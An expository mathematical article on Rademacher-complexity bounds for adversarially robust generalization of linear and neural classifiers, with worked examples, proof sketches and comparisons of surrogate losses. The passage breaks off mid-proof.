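# How adversarial risk bounds depend on the hypothesis class, for linear and neural classifiers

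## Adversarial risk and the measures of a hypothesis class

An adversarial risk bound is a theorem in statistical learning theory. It limits how much worse a trained classifier can do on new inputs than on its training inputs when an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every input. The limit depends on the hypothesis class, the set of functions that training chooses from, and it is looser for richer classes. The class might be all linear classifiers with weight norm at most W, or all neural networks of a given shape with limits on their weights.

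The study of adversarial risk grew out of a 2013 discovery by Szegedy and colleagues that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify it. Engineers responded with adversarial training, which fits the network to altered images. It worked well on the training images but much less well on new ones. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) and *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) then independently extended the classical theory of generalization to this setting.

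Adversarial risk adds an attacker to ordinary classification. An unknown distribution produces pairs (x, y), where x is a list of d numbers and y is a label, and the learner receives n independent pairs. With two classes, the label is +1 or −1, and the classifier f returns a single score whose sign is the prediction. With K classes, f returns K scores and predicts the class with the highest score. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures the error. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The risk of f, Risk(f), is its expected loss on a new pair, and Risk_n(f) is its average loss on the n training pairs.

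The attacker sees the finished classifier and may replace x with any x′ for which ‖x′ − x‖_r ≤ ε. For r = ∞ this means shifting every coordinate by up to ε; for r = 2 the Euclidean length of the whole shift is at most ε; for r = 1 the absolute shifts add up to at most ε. Image experiments mostly use r = ∞, often with ε = 8/255, which is eight steps on the usual scale of pixel brightness. The label stays as it was. The adversarial risk and its training average are then

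AdvRisk(f) = E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖_r ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

AdvRisk_n(f) = (1/n) Σ_i [ max over ‖x′_i − x_i‖_r ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x′_i), y_i) ]

and with ε = 0 both reduce to the ordinary quantities.

### A low training loss and a small gap

The robust generalization gap is the difference AdvRisk(f) − AdvRisk_n(f). The bounds concern only this difference, not the size of AdvRisk_n(f), so a classifier can have a small gap and still perform badly under attack. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example using VGG-19, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. After ordinary training, the paper's attack fooled the network on 100% of both the training and test images, so the gap was zero although the network was useless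 under attack. After adversarial training, the error under attack was 0.02% on the training images and 58.92% on the test images, a gap of 58.90 percentage points.

The figures that first motivated the theory are similar. Yin and colleagues quoted about 96% accuracy under attack on the CIFAR-10 training set, and 47% on the test set, for a residual network trained with the method of Madry and colleagues. Those figures are now out of date. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo et al., June 2026) compared eight training methods on one wide residual network at ε = 8/255. Test accuracy under attack ranged from 56% to 62%, and the gaps ranged from 2.86 to 10.36 points.

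Adding each gap to its test accuracy gives an accuracy of only 64% to 68% on the attacked training images. So most of the narrowing since 2018 comes from a poorer fit to the training set (from 96% down to roughly 66%), and a smaller part comes from better results on new images. The comparison is rough because the networks and attacks differ between the two reports, but the direction is clear enough. A large gap still appears in the VGG-19 result, which is also from 2026 and came from training until almost no error remained. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows how the gap grows during training, as test accuracy under attack peaks and then declines while the error on attacked training images keeps falling. The effect is milder at ε = 2/255 than at larger radii.

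All these measurements understate the worst case. Experimenters usually cannot compute the exact maximum inside the loss of a deep network, so they search for a bad x′ with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps that each raise the loss. A stronger search finds more errors. The best network in the comparison by Luo and colleagues had an accuracy of 61.87% against ten PGD steps, but 54.56% against AutoAttack, a combination of several attacks.

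### The generalization theorem

The tool that bounds the gap is older than adversarial examples. Let H be a set of functions h(x, y) with values in [0, 1]. In the application each h is the loss of one classifier in the hypothesis class. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n training pairs, every h in H satisfies

E[h(x, y)] ≤ (1/n) Σ_i h(x_i, y_i) + 2 Rad_S(H) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

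On the left is the risk, and the first term on the right is the training average. The middle term contains the empirical Rademacher complexity of H on the sample S,

Rad_S(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) Σ_i σ_i h(x_i, y_i) ],

where the σ_i are independent random signs, +1 or −1 with equal probability. It measures how well the best function in the class can line up with pure noise. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. Now take a class so rich that for every pattern of signs it contains a function equal to 1 at the plus signs and 0 at the minus signs. Half the signs are plus on average, so its complexity is 1/2, twice that is 1, and the bound is vacuous.

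The last term accounts for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. With δ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, it is about 0.022, so the bound on the gap between empirical and true risk depends almost entirely on the complexity.

Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) give a three-step proof in *Mathematics of Data Science*. Let Φ(S) be the largest value of risk minus training average over the class.

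1. Swapping one training pair for another moves Φ(S) by at most 1/n, since each loss lies in [0, 1]. McDiarmid's inequality, which keeps functions of this kind near their mean, then gives Φ(S) ≤ E[Φ(S)] + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Imagine a second sample of n fresh pairs, the "ghost sample". The risk equals the expected average on it, so E[Φ(S)] is at most the expected largest difference between the two sample averages.
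3. The i-th pair of one sample and the i-th pair of the other have the same distribution, so exchanging them changes nothing in expectation. A random sign σ_i in front of each difference therefore does no harm. Splitting the supremum in two leaves twice the expected Rademacher complexity.

This gives a bound in terms of the complexity averaged over samples. Applying McDiarmid's inequality again lets us use the complexity of the observed sample instead, because Rad_S(H) also changes by at most 1/n when one pair changes. Each application gets half of δ. The 3 in the bound comes from counting the first deviation once and the second twice.

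The theorem holds for all functions in the class at once because Φ(S) is a supremum over the class. It therefore covers whichever function the training algorithm picks after seeing the data, regardless of how the algorithm works. A guarantee for one function fixed in advance would not cover the function that training picks.

The Rademacher complexity bound holds in the same form for worst-case losses, as Yin and colleagues observed. For a fixed classifier, the maximum of ℓ(f(x′), y) over the attack ball is a function of (x, y) that lies in [0, 1], and its values on independent pairs are independent. The proof needs only these properties. Only the class whose complexity enters the bound changes. The complexity of the class of worst-case losses, or of worst-case margins, is called the adversarial Rademacher complexity, and bounding it is the hard part of the theory. The training average in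 the bound uses the exact maximum. The average found by PGD may be lower, and using it instead would void the guarantee.

In *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) quote a lower bound for classes with values in [−1, 1] that contain −h whenever they contain h. For such a class, the expected largest absolute gap is at least (Rademacher complexity − 1/√n)/2. So, up to constants, Rademacher complexity is the right measure of the largest gap in the class, though training may well return a function with a smaller gap.

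Constants vary between papers. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002), one of the founding papers, uses 2/n instead of 1/n in the definition and takes an absolute value inside the supremum, so its theorems have different factors. It also shows that such bounds are never much worse than those from the VC dimension, an older measure equal to the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. For a loss in [0, C], one can divide the loss by C, apply the theorem and multiply the resulting bound by C. This leaves the complexity term unchanged and multiplies the last term by C.

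### Linear functions by hand

In principle, one could estimate the complexity of a class by drawing random signs and searching for the function that fits them best. This search is too hard for interesting classes, so theorists derive bounds instead. The derivation takes a few lines for linear scores x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩, where the weights have Euclidean norm at most W and the inputs have Euclidean norm at most R.

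- For given signs, (1/n) Σ σ_i ⟨w, x_i⟩ equals (1/n) ⟨w, u⟩ with u = Σ σ_i x_i. The best w points along u and has length W, so the supremum is (W/n) ‖u‖_2.
- The mean of ‖u‖_2 is at most the square root of the mean of ‖u‖_2² (Jensen's inequality).
- Expanding ‖u‖_2² gives terms σ_i σ_j ⟨x_i, x_j⟩. Those with i ≠ j have mean zero, and the rest add up to Σ ‖x_i‖_2² ≤ nR².

Hence the complexity is at most (W/n) · √(nR²) = WR/√n. For the two inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with W = 1, u always has length √2, so the complexity is √2/2 ≈ 0.71, which equals the bound. If both inputs are (1, 0), u has length 2 or 0 with equal probability, and the complexity is only 0.5. The dimension d does not appear in the bound, and whether this remains true under attack is one of the main questions about linear classifiers.

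Other weight norms need the dual norm. For any exponent p, the largest value of ⟨w, u⟩ over all w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W is W ‖u‖_{p*}, where 1/p + 1/p* = 1. The norms ℓ_1 and ℓ_∞ are dual to each other, and ℓ_2 is its own dual. By the same fact, the most an ℓ_r attack of radius ε can lower a linear score is ε ‖w‖_{r*}. For example, let w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1. An ℓ_∞ attacker shifts the first coordinate down and the second up by 0.1 each, which lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, or 0.1 times the ℓ_1 norm of w, which is 7. An ℓ_2 attacker can lower the score by 0.5, and an ℓ_1 attacker can lower it by 0.4 by changing only the second coordinate.

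Awasthi and colleagues bounded the ordinary complexity for every p. Let N be the ℓ_{p*} norm of the d coordinate lengths, where each length is the Euclidean norm of that coordinate's values across the sample. The complexity is at least WN/(√2 n) for every p, and at most WN/n for p ≥ 2. For p = 1 the upper bound has an extra factor of √(2 log(2d)), and they show that the logarithm is necessary in general. For example, the inputs (3, 1) and (4, 0) have coordinate lengths 5 and 1. For p = ∞ this gives N = 6, so the bounds are 2.12W and 3W, and the exact value is 2.5W.

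### Margins and the contraction lemma

The theorem uses the complexity of a class of losses, while the calculation above is about scores, and margins connect the two. With two classes, the margin is y f(x). With K classes, it is the score of the true class minus the highest other score, so a true-class score of 2.0 and a highest other score of 1.5 give a margin of 0.5. The 0-1 loss jumps when the margin crosses zero, which makes it hard to analyse. The usual replacement is the ramp loss φ_γ, which is 1 for margins of zero or less, falls linearly, and reaches 0 at margin γ. This surrogate loss is never below the 0-1 loss and never above the indicator that the margin is at most γ. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is another surrogate, but it is unbounded above, so the theorem covers it only when the scores are bounded.

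Since φ_γ never increases with the margin, the worst-case loss is φ_γ evaluated at the smallest margin the attacker can achieve. With w = (3, −4), x = (1, 0.25) and y = +1, the margin is 2, and the worst ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.1 reduces it to 1.3. For γ = 2, this raises the loss from 0 to 0.35.

The slope of φ_γ is never steeper than 1/γ. For example, when γ = 2, the margins 2 and 1.3 differ by 0.7 and their losses differ by 0.7/2 = 0.35. By the contraction lemma, if a map stretches distances by at most a factor c, applying it to every function in a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most c, which is 1/γ for φ_γ. For a single example, this holds because the expectation over one sign is half the largest difference between two values, and the map stretches that difference by at most c. Bandeira and colleagues prove the general case by removing the map from one example at a time.

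For linear functions with fixed γ, the pieces combine into a margin bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w with ‖w‖_2 ≤ W satisfies

P(y⟨w, x⟩ ≤ 0) ≤ (1/n) Σ_i φ_γ(y_i ⟨w, x_i⟩) + 2WR/(γ√n) + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

With W = 10, R = 1, γ = 1 and n = 50,000, the complexity term is 0.089. A larger γ shrinks that term but raises the training average, because more examples then fall short of the margin. The bound for attacked inputs has the same form, but the training average uses worst-case margins and the complexity term is computed for the class of worst-case margins.

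### Covering numbers and matrix norms

For networks, the supremum over weights has no closed form, so one approach is to replace the infinite class with a finite one. A ζ-cover is a set of functions such that every function in the class is within ζ of one of them in root-mean-square difference on the sample. The covering number is the size of the smallest ζ-cover. Xiao and colleagues give the example of the one-dimensional functions x ↦ wx with |w| ≤ W and |x| ≤ R, for which about WR/ζ functions suffice. For W = R = 1 and ζ = 0.5, the two functions with w = −0.5 and w = 0.5 form a cover.

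Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of N functions with values in [−1, 1] by √(2 log N / n). Adding ζ for the distance to the cover gives a bound for the full class. In the example with n = 100, the cover of two functions yields 0.5 + 0.12 = 0.62, and a cover of ten, with ζ = 0.1, yields 0.1 + 0.21 = 0.31. The direct calculation gives WR/√n = 0.1, so both single-cover bounds are looser than necessary. Dudley's entropy integral, also known as chaining, gives a tighter bound by combining covers at many scales. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that Massart's lemma, contraction and Dudley's integral all hold for each fixed sample, whereas the ghost-sample step concerns the average over samples. PAC-Bayes bounds instead use randomly perturbed weights.

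A network multiplies its input by one weight matrix per layer, so bounds for networks also need a measure of the size of a matrix. Several measures are in use, and they can give different results even for matrices built from the numbers 3 and 4.

| Norm | Meaning | Diagonal matrix with entries 3, 4 | Single row (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Largest factor by which the matrix stretches a Euclidean length | 4 | 5 |
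| Frobenius | Square root of the sum of squared entries | 5 | 5 |
| ℓ_∞ operator | Largest ℓ_1 norm of a row | 4 | 7 |
| (2,1), by rows | Sum of the Euclidean norms of the rows | 7 | 5 |
| (2,1), by columns | Sum of the Euclidean norms of the columns | 7 | 7 |

The last two rows of the table often cause confusion because the two papers use the same (p,q) norm symbol for different limits on the weights. Yin and colleagues take the ℓ_p norm of each column and then the ℓ_q norm of the results, while Khim and Loh start from the rows.

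## Linear classifiers: rewriting the attack as a change to the function

For a linear classifier, the maximum over the attack ball has a simple formula. Khim and Loh use it to replace the classifier f with a new function Ψf whose ordinary loss equals the worst-case loss of f. They then apply the theory of ordinary risk to Ψf.

### The supremum transform

For two classes, the supremum transform of f is

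Ψf(x, y) = −y · [ max over ‖x′ − x‖_r ≤ ε of (−y) f(x′) ].

When y = +1, this is the lowest score the attacker can reach, and when y = −1 it is the highest. So Ψf depends on the label as well as the input.

The worst-case ramp loss is the ramp loss at the smallest margin the attacker can reach, and the same holds for any loss that never rises with the margin, such as the 0-1, hinge and cross-entropy losses. For y = +1 the smallest margin is the lowest score, so

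max of ℓ(f(x′), +1) = ℓ(min of f(x′), +1) = ℓ(Ψf(x, +1), +1).

For y = −1, the same argument works with the highest score. The two sides are equal, so this step doesn't loosen the bound. It holds for any continuous f, including a neural network. But no one has an efficient way to compute Ψf for a network, so Khim and Loh use a looser "tree transform" there.

For a linear classifier f(x) = θᵀx + b, where θ is the weight vector (w in the previous section), the attacker can move the score by at most ε‖θ‖_{r*} in either direction, as the dual-norm calculation showed. Hence

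Ψf(x, y) = θᵀx + b − yε‖θ‖_{r*}.

Multiplying by y gives the attacked margin, y f(x) − ε‖θ‖_{r*}. The attack lowers every margin by the same amount, wherever x lies.

Take θ = (3, −4), b = 0, x = (1, −0.5) and y = +1. The margin is 3 + 2 = 5. Attacks of radius 0.5 have these effects:

| Attack norm | Dual norm of θ | Worst input | Margin there |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ | 7 | (0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| ℓ_2 | 5 | (0.7, −0.1) | 2.5 |
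| ℓ_1 | 4 | (1, 0) | 3 |

The classifier is still right in all three cases.

### The complexity of the transformed class

Let F be a class of linear classifiers with ‖θ‖_2 ≤ M₂ and ‖θ‖_{r*} ≤ M, and let every training input satisfy ‖x_i‖_2 ≤ R. Write ΨF for the class of transformed functions. Khim and Loh's lemma is

Rad_S(ΨF) ≤ M₂R/√n + εM/(2√n).

The proof for b = 0 takes five steps.

1. Inserting the formula for Ψf shows that n · Rad_S(ΨF) is the mean, over the random signs, of the supremum of Σ σ_i θᵀx_i − ε‖θ‖_{r*} Σ σ_i y_i.
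2. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the two parts can be bounded separately.
3. The first part is the ordinary complexity of linear functions, which is at most M₂R√n before division by n.
4. In the second part, each −σ_i y_i is again a random sign. Let s be the sum of these n signs. The part is then ε times the mean of sup ‖θ‖_{r*} s. If s is negative, the supremum is at most 0. If s is positive, it is at most Ms.
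5. By symmetry, the positive part of s has half the mean of |s|, and the mean of |s| is at most √n by Jensen's inequality. The second part is therefore at most εM√n/2, and dividing by n gives the lemma.

The attack adds so little because it enters each function only through ‖θ‖_{r*}, a single number that is the same for all examples and so gives the class little extra freedom to fit random signs. Since a norm can't be negative, it can improve the fit only when s is positive, which is where the factor 1/2 comes from.

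For M₂ = 10, M = 20, R = 1, ε = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the ordinary term is 0.0447 and the attack term is 0.0045. But the attack term can still depend on the dimension d through M, which under an ℓ_∞ attack limits the ℓ_1 norm of θ. That norm can be up to √d times the Euclidean norm. The next section examines when this factor is unavoidable.

There is a gap in the published proof. Khim and Loh state the lemma for classifiers with an intercept b, but b disappears without comment in the first line of their calculation for the ordinary part. The intercept contributes b Σ σ_i to the supremum. If b could take any value, this would be infinite whenever the signs don't cancel. The lemma does assume a compact class, which keeps b finite, but no limit on b appears in the result. If |b| ≤ B, the contribution is (B/n) times the mean of |Σ σ_i|, or at most B/√n, and the corrected lemma reads

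Rad_S(ΨF) ≤ (M₂R + B)/√n + εM/(2√n).

With B = 1 and n = 50,000, the correction is 0.0045, which is negligible. For inputs far from the origin, B may have to be large, and then the correction matters.

### Two risk bounds

The generalization theorem and the contraction lemma now give a risk bound. Let ℓ be a loss with values in [0, 1] that falls with the margin and has slope at most 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the class satisfies

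AdvRisk(f) ≤ (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(Ψf(x_i, y_i), y_i) + 2M₂R/√n + εM/√n + 3 √( log(2/δ) / (2n) ),

plus 2B/√n if there is an intercept. With the numbers above and δ = 0.01, everything after the training average adds up to 0.12. Setting ε = 0 recovers the ordinary bound. The training average is the exact worst-case loss, which takes one norm and n margins to compute, with no need for projected gradient descent.

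Khim and Loh's other bound separates the effect of the attack from the ordinary training loss. It replaces the training average by

(1/n) Σ_i hinge(y_i f(x_i)) + ε‖θ‖_{r*} · q(f),

where q(f) is the share of training points whose margin is below 1 after the attack. To see why this works, compare the hinge loss of one point before and after the attack. If the margin was already below 1, the loss grows by exactly ε‖θ‖_{r*}. If the margin stays at 1 or more, the loss remains 0. If the attack pushes the margin from above 1 to below it, the loss grows by something in between. The average increase is therefore at most ε‖θ‖_{r*} q(f), and at least ε‖θ‖_{r*} times the share of points that were below 1 to begin with.

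Suppose four training points have margins 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.6, and an attack lowers each margin by ε‖θ‖_{r*} = 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The average hinge loss is 0.1 before the attack. The attacked margins are 2.3, 1.3, 0.8 and −0.1, which give an average loss of 0.325. Two of the four attacked margins are below 1, so the penalty is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. Adding it to the original loss gives 0.45, somewhat above the exact value of 0.325. If all four attacked margins were at least 1, the penalty would be zero regardless of the size of the weights, although M would still appear in the complexity term.

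Khim and Loh state this bound for the unbounded hinge loss, but their proof caps the loss at 1, which makes it the ramp loss with γ = 1. The left side should therefore be the adversarial ramp risk, and the bound on the error rate under attack still holds.

### The comparison with Wasserstein robustness

A penalty on the dual norm was already familiar from distributionally robust optimization, which seeks good performance on every distribution close to the training data. In a common version, an opponent may move the training points any distance as long as the average distance (the type-1 Wasserstein distance) is at most ε. For a linear classifier with the hinge or logistic loss and fixed labels, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) shows that the worst-case loss is the ordinary average loss plus ε‖θ‖_{r*}, without the factor q(f). *Regularization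 via Mass Transportation* (2017) also lets the opponent switch labels, where switching a label adds κ to the distance moved. The simple penalty returns as κ tends to infinity, as *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) explains.

In the four-point example this worst case is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, more than twice the exact adversarial loss of 0.325. It is larger because only the average shift is limited to 0.1, so the opponent can move a single point by the whole total of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Moving the point with margin 0.6 this far lowers the margin by 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, to −2.2. The loss at that point becomes 3.2, and the average over the four points is 0.8. An adversarial attacker can't do this, because no single input may move by more than 0.1.

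Khim and Loh prove that adversarial risk equals the worst-case risk over distributions within ε in the type-∞ Wasserstein distance, which limits the largest shift instead of the average one. For any other type of Wasserstein distance, the worst-case risk at the same radius is at least as large. Wasserstein robustness therefore guarantees adversarial robustness, but it penalizes large weights even when every training point is far from the decision boundary.

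### Two training procedures

Each bound suggests a way to train. The direct method minimises the worst-case hinge loss,

Σ_i max{0, 1 − y_i(θᵀx_i + b) + ε‖θ‖_{r*}},

over θ and b. Each term is the larger of zero and a convex function, so the whole problem is convex and standard solvers find the global minimum. The inner maximum of adversarial training has disappeared. The logistic loss has the same property, and *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) relies on it to analyse gradient descent for logistic regression under ℓ_∞ attacks.

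The other method minimises the ordinary hinge loss plus the penalty. This problem is non-convex because the share q(f) jumps as points cross the margin. Khim and Loh propose fixing q(f) at each of the values 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1 in turn, solving the resulting convex problems, and keeping the solution with the smallest objective when computed with its true q(f). For r = 2, each of these problems is essentially a support vector machine, the classical linear classifier with a penalty on the Euclidean norm. The published algorithm has a scaling error, because it sums the hinge losses without dividing by n but uses shares for its grid. Either the losses should be averaged or the grid should run over the counts 0 to n.

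The direct method looks preferable in most cases because it requires solving one problem instead of n + 1 and minimises the tighter bound. Khim and Loh offer the penalised version mainly because regularization is common, and they report no experiments with either method.

### Several classes and regression

With K classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector θ_k for each class. Khim and Loh apply the transform to each score separately, lowering the true class's score and raising every other score, each by its own ε‖θ_k‖_{r*}. A real attacker must use the same input shift for all the scores, so the transformed loss is at least the worst-case loss, but the two are no longer equal in general.

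The transform can greatly overstate how much an attack reduces the margin. Suppose the true class has weights (3, −4), its only close competitor has weights (1, −4), and the ℓ_∞ attack has radius 0.1. The margin between them depends on the difference of the weight vectors, (2, 0), so the attacker can reduce it by at most 0.2. The transform reduces it by 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, because it takes the worst case for each score separately, even though most shifts move both scores in the same direction.

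The complexity term also grows. For the ramp loss of width γ it becomes

(8K/γ) · ( M₂R/√n + εM/(2√n) ),

where M₂ and M now limit the norms of each θ_k. With two classes and γ = 1 the factor in front was 2. With K = 10 it is 80, and the earlier example gives 80 × 0.0492 = 3.9, so the bound is vacuous. Khim and Loh suggest that covering numbers might remove the linear dependence on K.

The monotonicity argument fails in regression because the loss |f(x) − y|^q rises on both sides of the numeric label y, so the attacker may do best by pushing the prediction either up or down. Khim and Loh therefore use two transforms, θᵀx + b + ε‖θ‖_{r*} and θᵀx + b − ε‖θ‖_{r*}, and take the larger loss. If the prediction is 5, the label is 4, and the attack can shift the prediction by 3.5, the extremes are 8.5 and 1.5, and the worst squared error is (8.5 − 4)² = 20.25. To get a risk bound, they cap the loss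 at C^q. For q ≥ 1, the slope is then at most qC^{q−1}, and the complexity term is 4qC^{q−1} times the expression in brackets above. Having two transforms contributes a factor of 2 to this term.

For squared error without a cap, the worst-case loss is (|y − f(x)| + ε‖θ‖_{r*})². *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends this formula to kernel methods, which fit a linear function to a large or infinite set of features computed from the input. The attacker in that paper shifts the features instead of the input. The formula then holds with the norm of f in the feature space replacing ‖θ‖_{r*}, and training reduces to a series of weighted ridge regressions. The resulting loss is also an upper bound on the loss under any attack on the input that moves the features no further than the allowed radius. No such exact formula is available when the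 attacker changes the input itself, so *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) trains on an upper bound.

### Surrogate losses and the best robust classifier

The direct training method minimises a hinge loss, but the goal is a low error rate under attack. Since the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, a worst-case hinge loss of 0.05 guarantees an adversarial error of at most 5%. The guarantee is much weaker when the classes overlap and no linear classifier gets the hinge loss near zero. Training then finds a classifier with nearly the smallest hinge loss in the class, but its adversarial error may still be far above the smallest possible.

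A surrogate loss is H-consistent for a hypothesis class H if, for every distribution, the adversarial 0-1 risk approaches its minimum over H whenever the surrogate risk approaches its own minimum over H. Convex worst-case losses are not H-consistent, as an example with a single input shows. Let x always be 0, let both labels be equally likely, and consider a linear classifier with b = 0 and ‖θ‖_{r*} = 0.1, under attacks of size ε = 0.1. The attacker can move the score to either side of zero, so the classifier's adversarial error is 1. Its worst-case hinge loss is 1.01. The constant classifier f = 1 has an adversarial error of only 1/2, but its average hinge loss is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. As θ shrinks toward 0, the difference in hinge loss vanishes while the difference in adversarial error stays at 1/2.

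Any convex loss φ has this weakness, because the average of φ(t) and φ(−t) is never below φ(0). When both labels are equally likely, a score of zero therefore always minimizes the expected loss, but under attack it is the worst choice. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, proved that worst-case convex losses fail even a weaker pointwise condition, called calibration, for a wide range of classes that contain the zero function. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives the corresponding result for linear classifiers. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, showed that any distribution-free bound on the excess adversarial error in terms of the excess surrogate risk must be at least 1/2, however small the surrogate excess, which makes such a bound useless in practice. The non-convex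 sigmoid loss fails in the same way.

The worst-case ramp loss, often called the margin loss, does better. In the example with γ = 1 it gives the undecided classifier a loss of 1 and the constant classifier a loss of 1/2, matching their adversarial errors. For linear classifiers with limited weights and |b| ≤ B, Zhong proves that

excess adversarial error ≤ (γ / min{B, γ}) · (excess worst-case ramp risk + m).

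Each excess is measured from the minimum over the class. The factor is 1 when the intercept limit B is γ, and 2 when B = γ/2. After contraction, a limit of B = γ adds only 2/√n to the risk bound, so the intercept is worth including.

The minimizability gap m is the smallest ramp risk in the class minus the average, over inputs, of the smallest loss achievable at each input separately. It is zero if one classifier can achieve the smallest loss at every input. Otherwise, the bound allows an error of size m even after perfect training. Zhong notes that one cannot hope to estimate or reduce m for a given class and distribution.

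For linear classifiers with ‖θ‖_2 = 1 and no intercept, Awasthi and colleagues proved that no continuous margin-based loss is H-consistent without assumptions on the data, and neither is its worst-case version. The second claim follows from the first by the supremum transform, because the worst-case loss under an ℓ_2 attack is φ(margin − ε), which is also a continuous function of the margin. The result refuted an earlier consistency claim by Bao, Scott and Sugiyama. In a simulation with points on the unit circle, noisy labels in one quadrant and an attack radius of 0.71, the best linear classifier had an adversarial error of 50.0%. Minimising the hinge, ramp or logistic loss gave an error of about 52.6% and a decision boundary about 37 degrees from the best one.

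Another of their simulations shows how much the width of the ramp matters. The two classes lie on line segments at distance 0.109 from the ideal boundary, and the attack radius is 0.1, so a perfectly robust linear classifier exists. Training with the hinge, logistic, sigmoid or standard ramp loss failed to find it and gave adversarial errors of 7% to 8%. Training with a ramp loss narrow enough to reach zero on these data succeeded. Awasthi and colleagues prove consistency in settings of this kind, where the best adversarial error is zero and a classifier in the class also attains the smallest possible surrogate risk.

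The ramp loss isn't convex, though, so minimising it loses the main advantage of the direct training method. Whether the hinge loss is good enough depends on the data. The example at x = 0 requires both labels to be equally likely. If one label has probability at least 1/2 + β at almost every input (Massart's noise condition) and B ≥ 1, Zhong proves a bound for the worst-case hinge loss with the factor (1 + 2β)/(4β), again with a minimizability gap. The factor is 1 when the labels are deterministic (β = 1/2) and 3 when β = 0.1.

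Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, reaches a similar conclusion for the class of all measurable functions. No convex loss is consistent for every distribution with this class either, but the standard counterexample is unusual because it spreads both classes uniformly over the same ball of radius ε. When the data have a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attack stays consistent under attack exactly when the best robust classifier is essentially unique. So when labels are nearly noise-free, as they are for clear photographs, coin-flip labels are a minor concern for the convex method. A linear class may still be too small to contain a good robust classifier, whichever surrogate is used.

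## Linear classifiers: which weight norm makes the bound depend on dimension

In Khim and Loh's bound, an attack adds an amount that depends on the dimension d only through M, the limit on the dual norm ‖w‖_{r*}. Yin and colleagues made this dependence explicit for ℓ_∞ attacks, and *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) did so for every attack norm. Both papers also prove lower bounds on the complexity.

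The bound applies to the class F of linear functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖_p ≤ W and no intercept. Rad_S(F) is the ordinary Rademacher complexity of this class, and AdvRad_S(F) is the Rademacher complexity of its margins under attack, y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖_{r*}.

### Upper and lower bounds

For ℓ_∞ attacks, Yin and colleagues proved that some constant c between 0 and 1 satisfies

max{ Rad_S(F), cεW d^{1−1/p}/√n } ≤ AdvRad_S(F) ≤ Rad_S(F) + εW d^{1−1/p}/√n.

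The power of d is √d when the class limits the Euclidean norm (p = 2), and 1 when it limits the ℓ_1 norm. For a general attack norm, let

D = max( d^{1−1/r−1/p}, 1 ).

The theorem of Awasthi and colleagues is then

max{ Rad_S(F), εWD/(2√(2n)) } ≤ AdvRad_S(F) ≤ Rad_S(F) + εWD/(2√n).

For r = ∞, the attack term in this upper bound is half the one that Yin and colleagues found. The attack terms in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √2. The complete bounds can differ by more, because the lower bound takes the maximum of its terms while the upper bound adds them, but only by a factor of at most 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

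D is the largest ℓ_{r*} norm that a vector with ℓ_p norm 1 can have. If p ≤ r*, this maximum is 1, attained by a vector with a single nonzero entry. If p > r*, a vector whose entries all equal d^{−1/p} attains the maximum. Its ℓ_p norm is 1 and its ℓ_{r*} norm is d^{1/r*−1/p}, which is the power of d in the formula because 1/r* = 1 − 1/r.

Small examples show that the complexity can lie near either end of this range. If all training inputs are zero, the ordinary complexity is zero and the attack term is all that remains. For the opposite case, take the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), both labelled +1, with p = 2, W = 1 and an ℓ_∞ attack of radius 0.1. The four sign patterns give these suprema:

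| Signs | Without attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| + + | 0.707 | 0.566 |
| − − | 0.707 | 0.849 |
| + − | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| − + | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Mean | 0.707 | 0.707 |

The attack makes one sign pattern harder to fit and the opposite pattern easier by the same amount, so the complexity doesn't change. At radius 1, the two changes don't cancel. The best fit to two plus signs is then w = 0, with value 0, while the fit to two minus signs rises to 2.12. The mean becomes 0.88, and the upper bound is 1.21.

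### Why the attack never lowers the complexity

The cancellation in the table is also the idea behind the proof of the lower bound. Let u = (1/n) Σ σ_i y_i x_i and v = (1/n) Σ σ_i. Inserting the attacked margin into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives

AdvRad_S(F) = E sup [ ⟨w, u⟩ − εv‖w‖_{r*} ],   (A)

where the supremum runs over all w with ‖w‖_p ≤ W. Flipping all n random signs doesn't change their distribution, but it replaces u by −u and v by −v. Hence

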